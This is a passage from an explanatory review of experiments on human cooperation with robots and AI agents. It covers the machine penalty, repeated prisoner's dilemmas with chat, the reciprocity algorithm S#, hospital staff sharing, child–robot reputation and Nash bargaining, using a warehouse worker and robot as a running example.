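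Guilt might therefore hold people back in Japan, but participants rated their feelings after choosing, so the study can't show that guilt influenced their choices. The researchers mention surveys in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe robots can have emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may have cared more about their reputation, or thought more about a person who might benefit from the agent's earnings. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

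### A group in which the label made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty in groups, although they had expected one. They analysed the choices of 236 people who played online in groups of three people and one program. Some groups read that the fourth player was a person, and others read that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

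In this four-player social dilemma, each token a player contributed returned 0.375 tokens to that player and the same amount to each of the others. A player always earned more by keeping a token, but if everyone contributed everything, each player would end the round with 150 tokens instead of 100.

Contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 or 40, as they usually do in such games. Contributions in groups with an AI label and groups with a human label differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, whatever the label. The label also had no reliable effect in a single prisoner's dilemma that they played afterwards with a member of their group.

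The margin of 5 tokens is probably somewhat optimistic because the calculation treats participants as independent, although the three people in each group reacted to each other. The researchers also added the test after registering their plans. Almost a fifth of participants doubted that the group was as described, but excluding them did not produce a significant effect.

A more basic limitation is that participants had little reason to pay attention to the fourth player, because they saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had contributed what. The program gave everything in every round in some groups and nothing in others, yet people's contributions hardly differed between these groups. It is therefore less surprising that the program's label had no effect. The experiment shows that one machine among several people need not disrupt cooperation, but not that people would treat the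 machine fairly if they could single it out.

### What might explain the different results

Repeated play doesn't seem to be enough to remove the penalty, even though a partner who is exploited in one round can stop cooperating in later ones. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds with each of three partners. The researchers introduced the partners as a person, a rule-based program and a language model, but all three were the same language model. Participants' beliefs about their partner still significantly affected how often they cooperated. Yasseri and colleagues describe another repeated game in which programs were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a program.

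In both of those games, people had a single partner whose choices they could follow. In the group experiment, they could not tell which choices were the machine's or direct their own at it. Each token a player kept meant 0.375 fewer tokens for each of two other people and for the program. Concern for those two people could have kept contributions up even if participants did not care about the program.

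Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment that also fits this explanation. The penalty appeared when people believed that all the other members of their group were machines. Playing in a group is therefore not enough to remove the penalty, and the presence of other people may be what removes it.

The stakes also differed. In the Trust game, the second player earned an extra 60 cents by taking everything instead of sharing. In the group experiment, 1,500 tokens were worth £1, so a player who kept all 100 tokens instead of contributing them earned about 4 pence more per round. With so little to gain from selfishness, people may have had less reason to distinguish between partners. Culture is a less likely explanation for the group result because the participants came from many countries, although the study did not compare countries.

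No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. A useful test would repeat the group game with each member's contributions visible. For now, designers can expect the penalty to be a bigger problem when one worker deals directly with one robot than when a robot joins a crew whose members share the result.

### Experiments with robots

Unlike these participants, the 70 people in the experiment by Hsieh and colleagues met a robot. They played their 20 rounds in the same room as Cozmo, and watched it drive back after making its hidden choice and turn to the screen as if to check the score. The researchers also told them that Cozmo would lose its memory if it did badly.

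Most people cooperated with Cozmo in the first round, even in the version with the weaker incentive to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Karpus and colleagues, the incentive was stronger, with a cooperation index of 0.4, but only 36% of participants cooperated with the agent. The difference may not be due to Cozmo's body, because the people playing with Cozmo knew that more rounds would follow, were playing for a chance at a voucher, and had heard what would happen to the robot if it lost. The Cozmo study also had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether people cooperated less with Cozmo than they would have with a person.

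Participants in a study by Hsieh and colleagues readily saw intentions in a robot, Cozmo. Its choices came in random order, but 56 of the 70 participants thought it was following a strategy, and 24 of them thought it was responding to their own choices. People with a stronger tendency to see human qualities in things cooperated slightly more. People were also less willing to share when Cozmo's score was high, unless their own was high too. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that people may become generous once they have secured enough for themselves, or that both scores may rise after mutual cooperation, which people then continue.

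Hsieh and colleagues cite a study in which people reciprocated towards Nao, a child-sized humanoid robot, as they did towards a person. Karpus and colleagues cite two studies of pairs in which people cooperated less with machines than with people. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true, because someone can respond to a robot's choices as they would to a person's and still cooperate less with it overall.

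In *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, Chen, Hu and Zhai (2023) asked participants to imagine receiving 100 yuan and decide how much to give to a partner, who had to accept the decision. Participants knew the partner only from a profile, pictures and a ten-second video of a person or a robot making simple gestures. In the first experiment, 18 students gave an average of 27.5 yuan to the person and 10.6 to the robot. The partner couldn't do anything in return, so the difference can't be due to distrust.

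Two larger experiments tested whether reminders about morality or reputation would change this. In the moral condition, participants were told that a person who received too little would be left penniless, and that a robot would go without maintenance and be scrapped. In the reputation condition, they were told that the partner would publicly evaluate their decision. The table gives the average amounts in yuan.

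| Experiment | Instructions | Given to person | Given to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 74 people | No moral warning | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Second | Moral warning | 32.3 | 34.4 |
| Second | No public evaluation | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Second | Public evaluation | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| Third, 128 people | No moral warning | 34.7 | 1.9 |
| Third | Moral warning | 37.9 | 34.4 |

Both kinds of instruction removed the difference between what people gave to the person and what they gave to the robot, while barely changing what they gave to the person. Chen and colleagues conclude that people think about morality and reputation without prompting when they share with a person, but need a reminder to do so with a robot. In the third experiment, the moral warning also made people more concerned about their reputation. In a statistical analysis, this concern accounted for about 46% of the warning's effect on sharing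 with the robot.

The moral warning, however, both reminded people of a rule and gave the robot something to lose. Participants may have been willing to consider a robot's interests all along, but seen no sign that it had any. An operator who wants to use this effect needs to describe the consequences truthfully. Falsely telling people that a robot will be scrapped would be the kind of self-serving deception that makes hidden influence objectionable.

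The exact figures call for caution. The money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by being generous. The same average of 10.61 yuan for the robot appears in the first and second experiments, and 34.38 appears in both the second and third, although the participants were different. Some of the test statistics are also too small to be significant at the levels the paper reports. The general pattern is plausible given the other studies, but these experiments can't establish how much a reminder would change what people do with real money and a robot in front of them.

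### Changing how people see a machine

If people exploit machines because they don't see a machine as someone they can wrong, a robot might get more cooperation by showing its internal state. Patten and Li examined this idea in *Effects of Interoceptive Inference in Mixed-Motive Human-Robot Teams*. Most attempts to reduce the bias against robots rely on outward social cues, but Patten and Li wanted to help people infer the robot's internal state. Their findings suggest that symbols representing internal states may not be enough to reduce exploitation.

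This kind of framing differs from cues that a robot gives through its body, which might work better. Another possible reason for the result is that a symbol shows a robot's state without giving people a reason to care about it. The moral warning gave them a reason by linking their choices to what would happen to the robot. A display is also more limited than conversation, which has removed the machine penalty in other studies.

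A machine's apparent character affects whether people want it as a partner. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested this with software agents in a mixed-motive video game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a room collecting coins of either colour. Players gain 1 point for each coin they take, but lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. With ten coins of each colour, both players get 10 points if they take only their own colour, but nothing if they each take five of each.

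The researchers trained selfish agents, which took any coin, and prosocial agents, which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each, which replaced half its actions with random ones. In the first two studies, 200 people played twelve one-minute rounds with the four agents. The players rated each agent's warmth, meaning how well-intentioned it seemed, and its competence, and said which agents they preferred. In a third study, 301 people each played with one agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone.

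People found the prosocial agents much warmer, and each extra point of warmth about doubled the odds that they would choose to play with the agent again. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the participant's own score (0.24 versus 0.10 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1). Perceived competence alone had no clear effect. In the first two studies, people even preferred agents that seemed less competent, but the researchers did not determine why.

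These results show what makes people want to keep a machine as a partner, but not whether they treat it well. Someone who planned to take an agent's coins would also prefer a harmless, clumsy one. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because warmth still predicted people's preferences after controlling for scores. But the study did not test whether people took fewer coins from agents they found warm.

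Some participants did feel bad about exploiting the prosocial agents. One wrote that an agent had been so nice that they tried not to take many of its points, while another admitted to stealing coins because it was easy. McKee and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the finding that people are keen to exploit kind machines. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because people in the American Trust game and prisoner's dilemma still felt some guilt towards the agent, though less than towards a person, and Coins had no human partner for comparison. Participants in Coins also watched the agent hold back for a minute, which may have made its restraint harder to ignore than a label and a single choice.

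People may treat a robot worse if it seems unable to learn. The psychologist Paolo Buttazzoni's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (University of Turku) describes studies in which participants imagined a cashier undercharging them by mistake. They were more dishonest about the error when a robot cashier learned slowly than when it learned fast, but a human cashier's learning speed made no difference. Participants didn't meet a robot or keep any real money, but the result suggests that some people excuse their dishonesty by thinking it would be pointless to report a robot's mistake.

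Changing the consequences of selfishness may raise cooperation more reliably than changing how the machine comes across. In the experiment where people believed that their whole group consisted of machines, members could reward or punish each other. Mutzner and colleagues report that punishment alone raised cooperation, but only rewards and punishments together closed the gap. Most robots can't fine a co-worker or pay them a bonus, but a robot that works with the same person every day can make its help depend on how that person has behaved.

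## How reciprocity and conversation sustain cooperation

A warehouse worker who leaves the restocking to a robot today may find tomorrow that the robot has stopped restocking too. She loses nothing by leaving the work to the robot if they work together only once, but over many shared shifts she may do better by helping, even if she cares only about her own orders.

### Why repetition changes the incentives

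The warehouse payoffs are 30 orders each if both restock and 17 each if neither does. If only one restocks, that one gets 0 and the other gets 37. Suppose that after each shift, the human and the robot will share another with probability δ. The robot follows a strategy called "grim trigger", which means it restocks until either of them fails to, and then never restocks again.

The two can expect to share 1/(1 − δ) shifts in all, so a worker who always restocks can expect to fill 30/(1 − δ) orders. If she defects in the first shift, she fills 37 orders then and 17 in every later shift, which gives an expected total of 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

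30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 30 ≥ 37 − 20δ, so δ must be at least 7/20, or 0.35. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8 in their experiment. At that value the worker can expect five shifts, in which she would fill 150 orders by cooperating and 105 by defecting from the start.

The calculation depends on nobody knowing which shift will be the last. If the robot's contract ends on Friday, a selfish worker defects that day because no punishment can follow, and she expects the robot to do the same. Nothing she does on Thursday can change that, so she has no reason to cooperate on Thursday either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to Monday. Few people reason that far ahead, but an operator who announces a robot's last day still weakens the incentive to cooperate with it.

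Repetition with no known end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a worker gains nothing by restocking for a robot that never restocks. Suppose she chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, and doesn't know which the robot will choose. With δ at 0.8, she can expect the following totals.

| | Robot plays grim trigger | Robot always defects |
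|---|---|---|
| **Worker plays grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Worker always defects** | 105 | 85 |

These payoffs make a stag hunt. The worker does better to start by cooperating if she thinks the robot will reciprocate with a probability above 17/62, or about 27%. Her choice now depends on what she expects of the robot, and a conversation can change that expectation.

### Responding to a defection

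Robots also fail to help for reasons unrelated to their objectives, such as a flat battery or a blocked aisle. A strategy that deters selfishness may handle such accidents badly. The table shows what happens if the worker and the robot use the same strategy and the robot accidentally fails to restock once.

| Strategy | Rule | After the accident | Later orders per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Restock whatever the partner does | Both restock | 30 each |
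| Tit-for-tat | Restock first, then copy the partner's last choice | They take turns defecting | 18.5 each on average |
| Grim trigger | Restock until either defects, then never again | Both defect for good | 17 each |

Always cooperating restores cooperation immediately after an accidental defection, but it gives a selfish worker no reason to restock. Tit-for-tat does deter selfishness when δ is 0.8, but a single accident leads to repeated defections. If the robot defects by accident, the worker defects in the next shift, while the robot copies her earlier cooperation and restocks alone. They swap roles in the shift after that and keep alternating until one of them forgives or slips again, whereas under grim trigger they never return to cooperation.

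A short punishment can avoid both problems. Suppose that after any defection both sides stop restocking for one shift and then start again. A worker who defects gains 7 orders and then loses 13 if there is another shift. With δ at 0.8, the expected loss is 10.4, so defecting still leaves the worker worse off, and an accidental defection leads to only one shift without restocking. Punishment can also be random. Anwar and Georgalos note that once δ reaches 17/30, or about 0.57, there are equilibria in which a player sometimes forgives. At exactly that value, a player who cooperated while their partner defected cooperates next time with probability 10/17.

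If the robot stops restocking for one shift as a punishment without explaining why, the worker could reasonably conclude that it has stopped for good.

### A learning algorithm that sends messages

A robot that meets many people in many situations can't rely on one fixed strategy, because what counts as cooperating differs between games. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the ability to communicate may matter as much as sophisticated learning, citing S#, a learning algorithm that Crandall and colleagues introduced in 2018.

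S# uses a description of the game to work out which compromises are possible. Some favour the algorithm, some favour its partner, and in some the two take turns. It picks five and prepares two strategies for each. One keeps to the compromise whatever the partner does. The other also keeps to it, but punishes a partner who breaks it until the partner has lost more than they gained by breaking it. In the warehouse, one shift of punishment is enough, because a worker who defects and is then punished fills 54 orders in two shifts instead of 60. S# also has three other strategies, including one that guarantees the best worst-case result and one that learns the best response to the partner's behaviour.

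The algorithm uses a target payoff to choose among the strategies. It rules out those that seem unable to reach the target, follows one of the others for several rounds, and then moves the target towards what it earned. If a partner keeps refusing a lopsided deal, the target falls until a fairer deal meets it. The algorithm then tends to keep that deal.

The researchers first compared a version without messages, S++, with 24 other algorithms over games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ was the only one that ranked near the top on all six measures at every length. Tit-for-tat and similar algorithms did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full range of two-player games. But with human partners, S++ reached the mutually cooperative outcome in less than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently in these games either.

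S# adds messages from a fixed list. Before a round, it can propose a deal, threaten to punish a breach, complain about one, announce that it is punishing, or offer forgiveness. Each message reflects the strategy the algorithm is following, so it usually matches the algorithm's next move. S# also favours strategies that fit its partner's proposals, provided the proposed deal could meet its target. To avoid exploitation, it gives less weight to proposals from a partner who breaks them, and it stops sending messages to a partner who keeps ignoring its proposals.

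In three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, the messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and S# and between pairs of people. Two copies of S# did better than either kind of pair. People often stopped cooperating after several rounds of mutual cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share didn't keep their word. The researchers calculated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as two copies of S# if they had avoided these two habits.

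The screen hid whether the partner was a person or a program, and many participants couldn't tell. The study therefore shows that a machine can use promises and threats effectively, but it doesn't show that people respond to them when they know their partner is a machine.

### Chatting with a partner known to be a machine

Anwar and Georgalos told participants what kind of partner they had. Each of the 234 participants, from two British universities, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the warehouse payoffs. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Most participants played with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and each new game began with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier games. The experiment paid 8 pence per point for one randomly chosen game, so defecting on a cooperative partner could earn an extra 56 pence per round.

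One group could not communicate with GPT-5.2. Another could chat with it freely for three minutes before each game, and a third for two minutes before every round. The fourth group played with other participants and could chat for 40 seconds before every round.

| Partner | Chat | People | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
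| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single conversation before a game raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points. The effect appeared in the first round, when 58% cooperated without chat and 92% cooperated after one conversation. Chatting again before every later round added less than one point.

People cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with each other. Participants chose to cooperate 8 points more often with GPT-5.2, but this difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The gap was larger for how often both players cooperated (83% with GPT-5.2, 69% between people), but that measure is a poor guide to people's attitudes because it also depends on how cooperative the partner was.

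These results fit the idea that conversation can remove the machine penalty, but they can't prove it. No group of people played each other without chat, so the experiment can't show how large the penalty was without conversation. Anwar and Georgalos infer a penalty from how often people without chat defected on a partner that had opened by cooperating.

The groups also differed in location. The two that chatted with GPT-5.2 took part in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, which is unlikely to explain an effect of 35 points but could matter for a difference of 8. People also had three times as long to talk to GPT-5.2 as to each other, because the researchers allowed for delays in its replies.

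### The strategies people used

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies people used. They found the mixture of six candidate strategies that best reproduces people's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. The table gives the estimated percentages. "Other" combines a strategy that punishes for two rounds with one that repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
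|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Other | 5 | 20 | 42 | 12 |

Chat almost eliminated constant defection, which was the clearest change. With chat before every round, people also seemed to reciprocate (play tit-for-tat) with other people but cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation would be odd towards a partner many of them had exploited without chat. The difference in tit-for-tat was statistically solid, but the difference in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance.

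The method also has trouble telling some strategies apart, because until someone defects, a person who always cooperates makes the same choices as one who plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Only about 16% of the rounds in the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 came after a defection and could help distinguish these strategies. The strategies that fit people's choices also may not be the ones they have in mind. When pairs of people discussed their moves in another repeated prisoner's dilemma, Cooper and Kagel found that the strategies they discussed differed from those this method estimated, because the pairs were improvising. A designer therefore shouldn't conclude that people who have talked to a robot will keep helping it after it fails to cooperate.

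### Why one conversation was enough

GPT-5.2 was a very predictable partner. It cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, with or without chat, and rarely defected first. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat, and the human defected first in almost all of those games. With one chat, it broke down in 27% of games, and the human defected first in 82% of those.

The agent's behaviour at the start of a game was therefore much the same in every group, and the conversation mainly changed what people did. In the stag hunt between strategies, a person only needs to believe that the chance of reciprocity is above 27% to have reason to cooperate. A partner that proposes cooperation and says how it will respond to defection could easily raise someone's belief above that level. In conversations before a game, 98% of GPT-5.2's contributions stated some rule for playing,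 compared with 21% of people's. Once the game started, the agent mostly did as it had said, so little needed repairing in later conversations. Anwar and Georgalos did not measure what people expected, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

They advise designers to give a machine a chance to agree on a rule and to make its behaviour match its words. The machine may not need a humanlike appearance or emotional language. This is encouraging for warehouse robots, most of which have neither, but a chat partner in a laboratory differs in several ways from a robot working on a shared task.

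In the first round of each game, GPT-5.2 tended to cooperate without persuasion. A contractor's robot would do so only if cooperating served its objective. If the robot proposed cooperation in an opening conversation and then left the worker to restock alone, she could become more wary of the next such conversation.

Both players in the experiment also saw exactly what the other had chosen. A half-empty shelf is harder to interpret, because the robot may have defected, broken down or run out of time. Anwar and Georgalos took their design from an earlier experiment between people in which the computer misreported one choice in ten. In that experiment, chatting before every round raised cooperation by 11 points more than chatting once. The two experiments differed in the kind of partner as well as in the errors, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered. Still, a robot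 that sometimes fails by accident probably needs to explain itself as it goes along.

### Promises and threats

People can encourage a partner to cooperate by promising to reciprocate or by threatening to retaliate against defection. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats only half the time. In the conversations with GPT-5.2, participants cooperated after 94 to 98% of their promises to do so if the partner cooperated. They retaliated after only 50% of 108 threats when the partner had just defected.

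However, these figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 wrote most of them. With chat before every round, 558 contributions contained a threat, and only about 14 of those came from people. The pattern therefore mainly describes a language model that threatened freely and then often cooperated anyway. Some of its threats may have been warnings about how it would respond to the next defection, in which case cooperating was consistent with them. People in this group only 26 times stated a rule that the researchers could check, and they followed it 22 times.

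Pairs of people cooperated after 85% of contributions that included a commitment and after 78% of those that didn't, a difference that could be chance. Their messages were usually about two words long and never contained a threat, perhaps because people who trust each other enough to write "both A" don't need to discuss punishment.

Unreliability weakens a threat more when the punishment is short. If the warehouse robot retaliates only half the time, and for just one shift, a worker who defects can expect to lose 5.2 orders, which is less than the 7 she gains. If the retaliation is permanent but equally unreliable, she can expect to lose 26, which is still more than she gains. A designer who wants a forgiving robot therefore has to make its retaliation dependable, or the worker will learn that she can ignore it.

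### Sharing resources under time pressure

Erin Chiou and John Lee studied cooperation in a busier setting than laboratory conversations, where people have nothing else to do. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) describes the work in detail. Participants ran a simulated hospital while a software agent ran the one next door. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon for a minute, and each hospital began with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, and they swapped halfway through an eight-minute session. Both could therefore gain by lending staff, but whoever lent a nurse risked not getting one back.

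The conflict was mild because the instructions were to treat as many patients as possible and the screen showed the combined result. In the first version, each side could ask for staff and the other could agree or refuse. A more cooperative agent agreed to every request when it had one or two patients waiting, to 75% with three or four, and to 50% with five or six. It also checked whether the participant had staff to spare before asking. A less cooperative agent agreed to 50%, 25% and none of the requests in the same three situations, and asked without checking.

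Thirty-six people worked with both agents, starting each session in the quiet period. Counting only requests for staff who were available, people agreed to 36% of requests from the more cooperative agent and 23% from the less cooperative one. The agents had agreed to 54% and 28% of people's requests, respectively. People helped the more cooperative agent more, but returned only part of the extra help it gave them. The two hospitals together treated slightly more patients when the agent was more cooperative.

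Another 36 people began with the busy period. Many were slow to ask for help, and their requests peaked only as the rush was ending. They still agreed to requests from the agent. *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*, which reports both experiments, concludes that early pressure undermined proactive cooperation but had little effect on reactive cooperation. A robot that waits for an overloaded partner to ask may therefore wait too long, even if the partner would accept help.

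The follow-up removed requests. Either side could send staff to the other, and the receiver couldn't refuse. Social scientists call this reciprocal exchange, as opposed to the negotiated exchange of the first version. It also appears in *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (Chiou, Lee and Su, 2019). Fifty people took part, half with each kind of agent, and all began with the busy period.

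In the follow-up, the two hospitals together treated an average of 36.0 patients, compared with 32.6 under the same conditions in the negotiated version. People lent more staff, and at better times. These results may favor robots that help without being asked. However, the follow-up also had different participants, a redesigned screen and an agent that acted faster, and Chiou accepts that the form of exchange may not explain the whole improvement.

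The agent's cooperativeness no longer affected the combined result. Participants even seemed to reciprocate more with the less cooperative agent, sending back 13 to 18% more staff than they received, compared with 5 to 6% more for the more cooperative one. But the less cooperative agent sent staff at random, often staff the participant couldn't use. Participants returned many of them during their own busy period, when they should have been holding on to staff, so this reciprocity helped nobody.

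Participants also seemed not to notice that the more cooperative agent was choosing its help carefully. One person who worked with the less considerate agent thought it weighed its own needs and then gave what it could, just as they did. Restraint and good timing are hard for a partner to see, so a robot may have to mention them to get credit. Another participant found it a burden to deal with a partner they couldn't communicate with.

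### When strategies stay misaligned

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation between partners who both want it, but it can also prolong conflict. In Jayaraman's online game about a shared resource, teams whose members began with similar motives cooperated steadily. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* reports that teammates generally trusted cooperative players more, though this trust declined when strategies stayed misaligned.

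Tit-for-tat is one possible explanation for this. A cooperative player whose teammate keeps taking from the shared resource can either keep losing or start taking too. If she retaliates, her teammate sees that she has stopped cooperating and may not realise why. Each then has recent evidence that the other is selfish. Jayaraman's summary does not test this explanation, and players may instead have become disillusioned with the whole team.

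Perceived skill could make the problem worse. Uncooperative players often thought they were more skilled, which may have encouraged them to put their own score first. They could also mistake a teammate's sacrifice for incompetence.

Messages helped by reducing uncertainty about a teammate's motives and abilities and by steering teams towards cooperation. Jayaraman proposes that cooperative players should start these conversations, and that designers should emphasise the shared goal and correct players' impressions of each other's competence. The proposals are sensible, but the summary doesn't report how large the effects were or whether the remedies worked. A robot could at least say that it is retaliating, why, and what would make it stop, as S# does.

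### What a robot's reputation can do

A robot in a school or a station may never meet the same person twice, so it can't reward or punish them later, but other people may have seen how it behaved. Cooperation that depends on how a partner has treated others is called indirect reciprocity. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) tested it with a small physical robot called Dash in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*.

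Children aged 8 to 10 from one primary school played a stag hunt with a robot, using LEGO bricks. The child and the robot each started with three bricks and chose whether to play or keep them. If both played their bricks, each ended up with five. If only one did, that player lost all three and the other kept three. If neither did, both kept three. The children were collecting bricks for a tower they were building together.

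Before playing, each child watched Dash play with another child, whom the researchers had asked to cooperate. In half the sessions, Dash said it would play and pushed its bricks forward, and in the other half, it said it wouldn't and stayed still. A researcher outside the room controlled the robot. The researchers excluded 15 children from the analysis because a child in the demonstration hadn't cooperated as asked, which left 116. Of those who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep its bricks.

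The difference is large, and it comes from children with a robot in front of them rather than adults reading a label on a screen. But the children may only have used the robot's past behavior to predict what it would do next. A child who cares only about bricks should play if the chance that the robot will play is above 60%, since cooperating then brings more than three bricks on average. Seeing the robot cooperate makes that chance look higher. To find out whether children also reward a robot for having treated someone well, researchers would need a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains more by defecting on a cooperative partner. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that trust plays a part in the stag hunt and suggest studying it separately.

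They then simulated a robot that learns from its own results while meeting one child after another. Each new child has seen the robot's previous choice and cooperates at the rates from the experiment. A robot that always cooperates would earn an average of 4.05 bricks per game (0.81 × 5), compared with 3 for one that always defects. Cooperation is better in the long run, but a robot that has just defected can't learn this from its next game. If it cooperates in that game, it earns only 1.8 bricks on average (0.36 × 5), because the child has seen it defect.

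Researchers tested three standard learning methods on this problem over 2,000 rounds. Two of them, whose settings had been tuned to maximise cooperation, cooperated about 95% and 93% of the time. The third, which had no such tuning, cooperated about 60% of the time. A school would probably remove a real robot that annoyed people for 2,000 encounters while it learned. Its designers could instead build in the knowledge that a bad reputation takes time to repair. By these figures, the robot loses 1.2 bricks on average on its first cooperative move after a defection, but each later one earns it 1.05 more than defecting would, so it more than recovers this loss after two more games.

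## How people and robots bargain over tasks and resources

Promises and threats can keep a deal going in a repeated game, but they don't determine what the deal should be. In the warehouse, the obvious deal was for both the worker and the robot to restock. But when several deals would leave both better off and each side prefers a different one, the two have to bargain.

### Issues, values and fallbacks

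Suppose the worker and the contractor's robot both need the packing bench, the goods lift and the loading bay, and can divide a shift's use of each in any proportion. These three resources are the issues of the negotiation. In this example, each side's value for an issue is the number of extra orders it could fill with sole use of that resource.

| | Packing bench | Lift | Loading bay |
|---|---|---|---|
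| **Worker** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Robot** | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each side also has a fallback, which is its payoff if the talks fail. Without an agreement, the worker and the robot get in each other's way and fill only 2 extra orders each. One side opens with an offer, such as half of everything, and the two exchange counteroffers until they agree, one gives up or time runs out.

Splitting everything equally gives each side 5 extra orders, which is better than the fallback. But the worker hardly needs the loading bay, and the robot hardly needs the bench. Each side gets 7.5 extra orders if the worker takes the whole bench, the robot takes the whole bay, and they share the lift equally. They are unlikely to find this trade unless they learn that they value the issues differently.

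The lift is harder to settle, because both sides value it at 3 and whatever one gains the other loses. Their payoffs add up to 15 however they share it, so a robot that aimed for the largest total would have no reason to prefer one split to another. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of both sides' gains over their fallbacks, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. At 7.5 each, both gain 5.5 and the product is 30.25, whereas halving everything gives only 9.

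Now suppose the contractor finds other work for the robot, which raises its fallback from 2 to 4. If the worker gets a share x of the lift, she fills 6 + 3x extra orders and the robot fills 9 − 3x. The product of their gains is

(6 + 3x − 2)(9 − 3x − 4) = (4 + 3x)(5 − 3x).

The two factors always add up to 9, so their product is largest when both are 4.5. The worker then gets a sixth of the lift and fills 6.5 extra orders, and the robot fills 8.5.

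Nash's rule also doesn't require comparing one side's payoffs with the other's, such as clean floor tiles with a good dinner. Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by 1,000, including its fallback, multiplies every product of the two sides' gains by 1,000, so the best agreement stays the same. The rule does not describe how the two sides reach that agreement. In the standard model of offers and counteroffers, delay reduces the value of an agreement to both sides, and the more patient side gets more. A robot that can wait all night therefore has an advantage over a worker whose shift ends at five.

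### Who sets the robot's values and fallback

The worker lost an order when the robot's fallback rose, although nothing about the bench, the lift or the bay had changed. If the contractor has other work for the robot, the higher fallback gives it ordinary bargaining power. But the fallback is a number in the robot's software, so the contractor could enter 4 when the true figure is 2, and the worker would have no easy way to check.

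Someone also has to decide how hard the robot should bargain. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car, either in person or through a bot they programmed. They rated how tough, deceptive and pleasant they or their bot should be. The magazine also reports that people's attitudes to such tactics change with experience. Two identical robots could therefore bargain very differently because their owners have had different experiences. A robot that serves several people also needs a way to combine their wishes before it can bargain for them.

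One safeguard is to base the fallback on something both sides can see, such as the number of orders the robot filled on earlier shifts without an agreement. The worker could then dispute the figure. Laboratory studies provide little evidence on this question, because researchers usually set the robot's values and both fallbacks themselves.

### Bargaining with a software agent

*Grumpy & Pinocchio* (Mell and Gratch, 2017) describes the Interactive Arbitration Guide Online (IAGO), a web platform on which people bargain with software agents. A person can make offers that cover only some of the issues, share their preferences, ask about the agent's preferences, and send emoticons. An agreement becomes binding only when both sides formally accept a complete division.

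In one experiment, 196 people each had ten minutes to divide five units each of spices, bananas, gold and iron with an agent. A unit was worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the person, in that order, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the agent. If they didn't reach a deal, each side got 4 points. Dividing everything evenly would give each side about 25 points, and trading so that each side got all of the two items it valued most would give each 35.

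The agent worked out the person's preferences by elimination. It started with every possible ranking of the four goods and struck out those that contradicted what the person had said. If several rankings remained, it assumed the one that suited it best. It then proposed trades of one unit of the person's presumed favourite for one unit of its own. It accepted an offer if it gained something and the person did not gain much more than it did.

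Mell and Gratch compared four agents that followed the same rules for offers and never lied. Two were open and answered direct questions about their preferences. The other two were guarded and revealed a preference only after the person had revealed one. One agent of each type was nice, sending apologetic messages and showing sad faces when it received a poor offer. The other was nasty, sending curt messages and showing angry faces.

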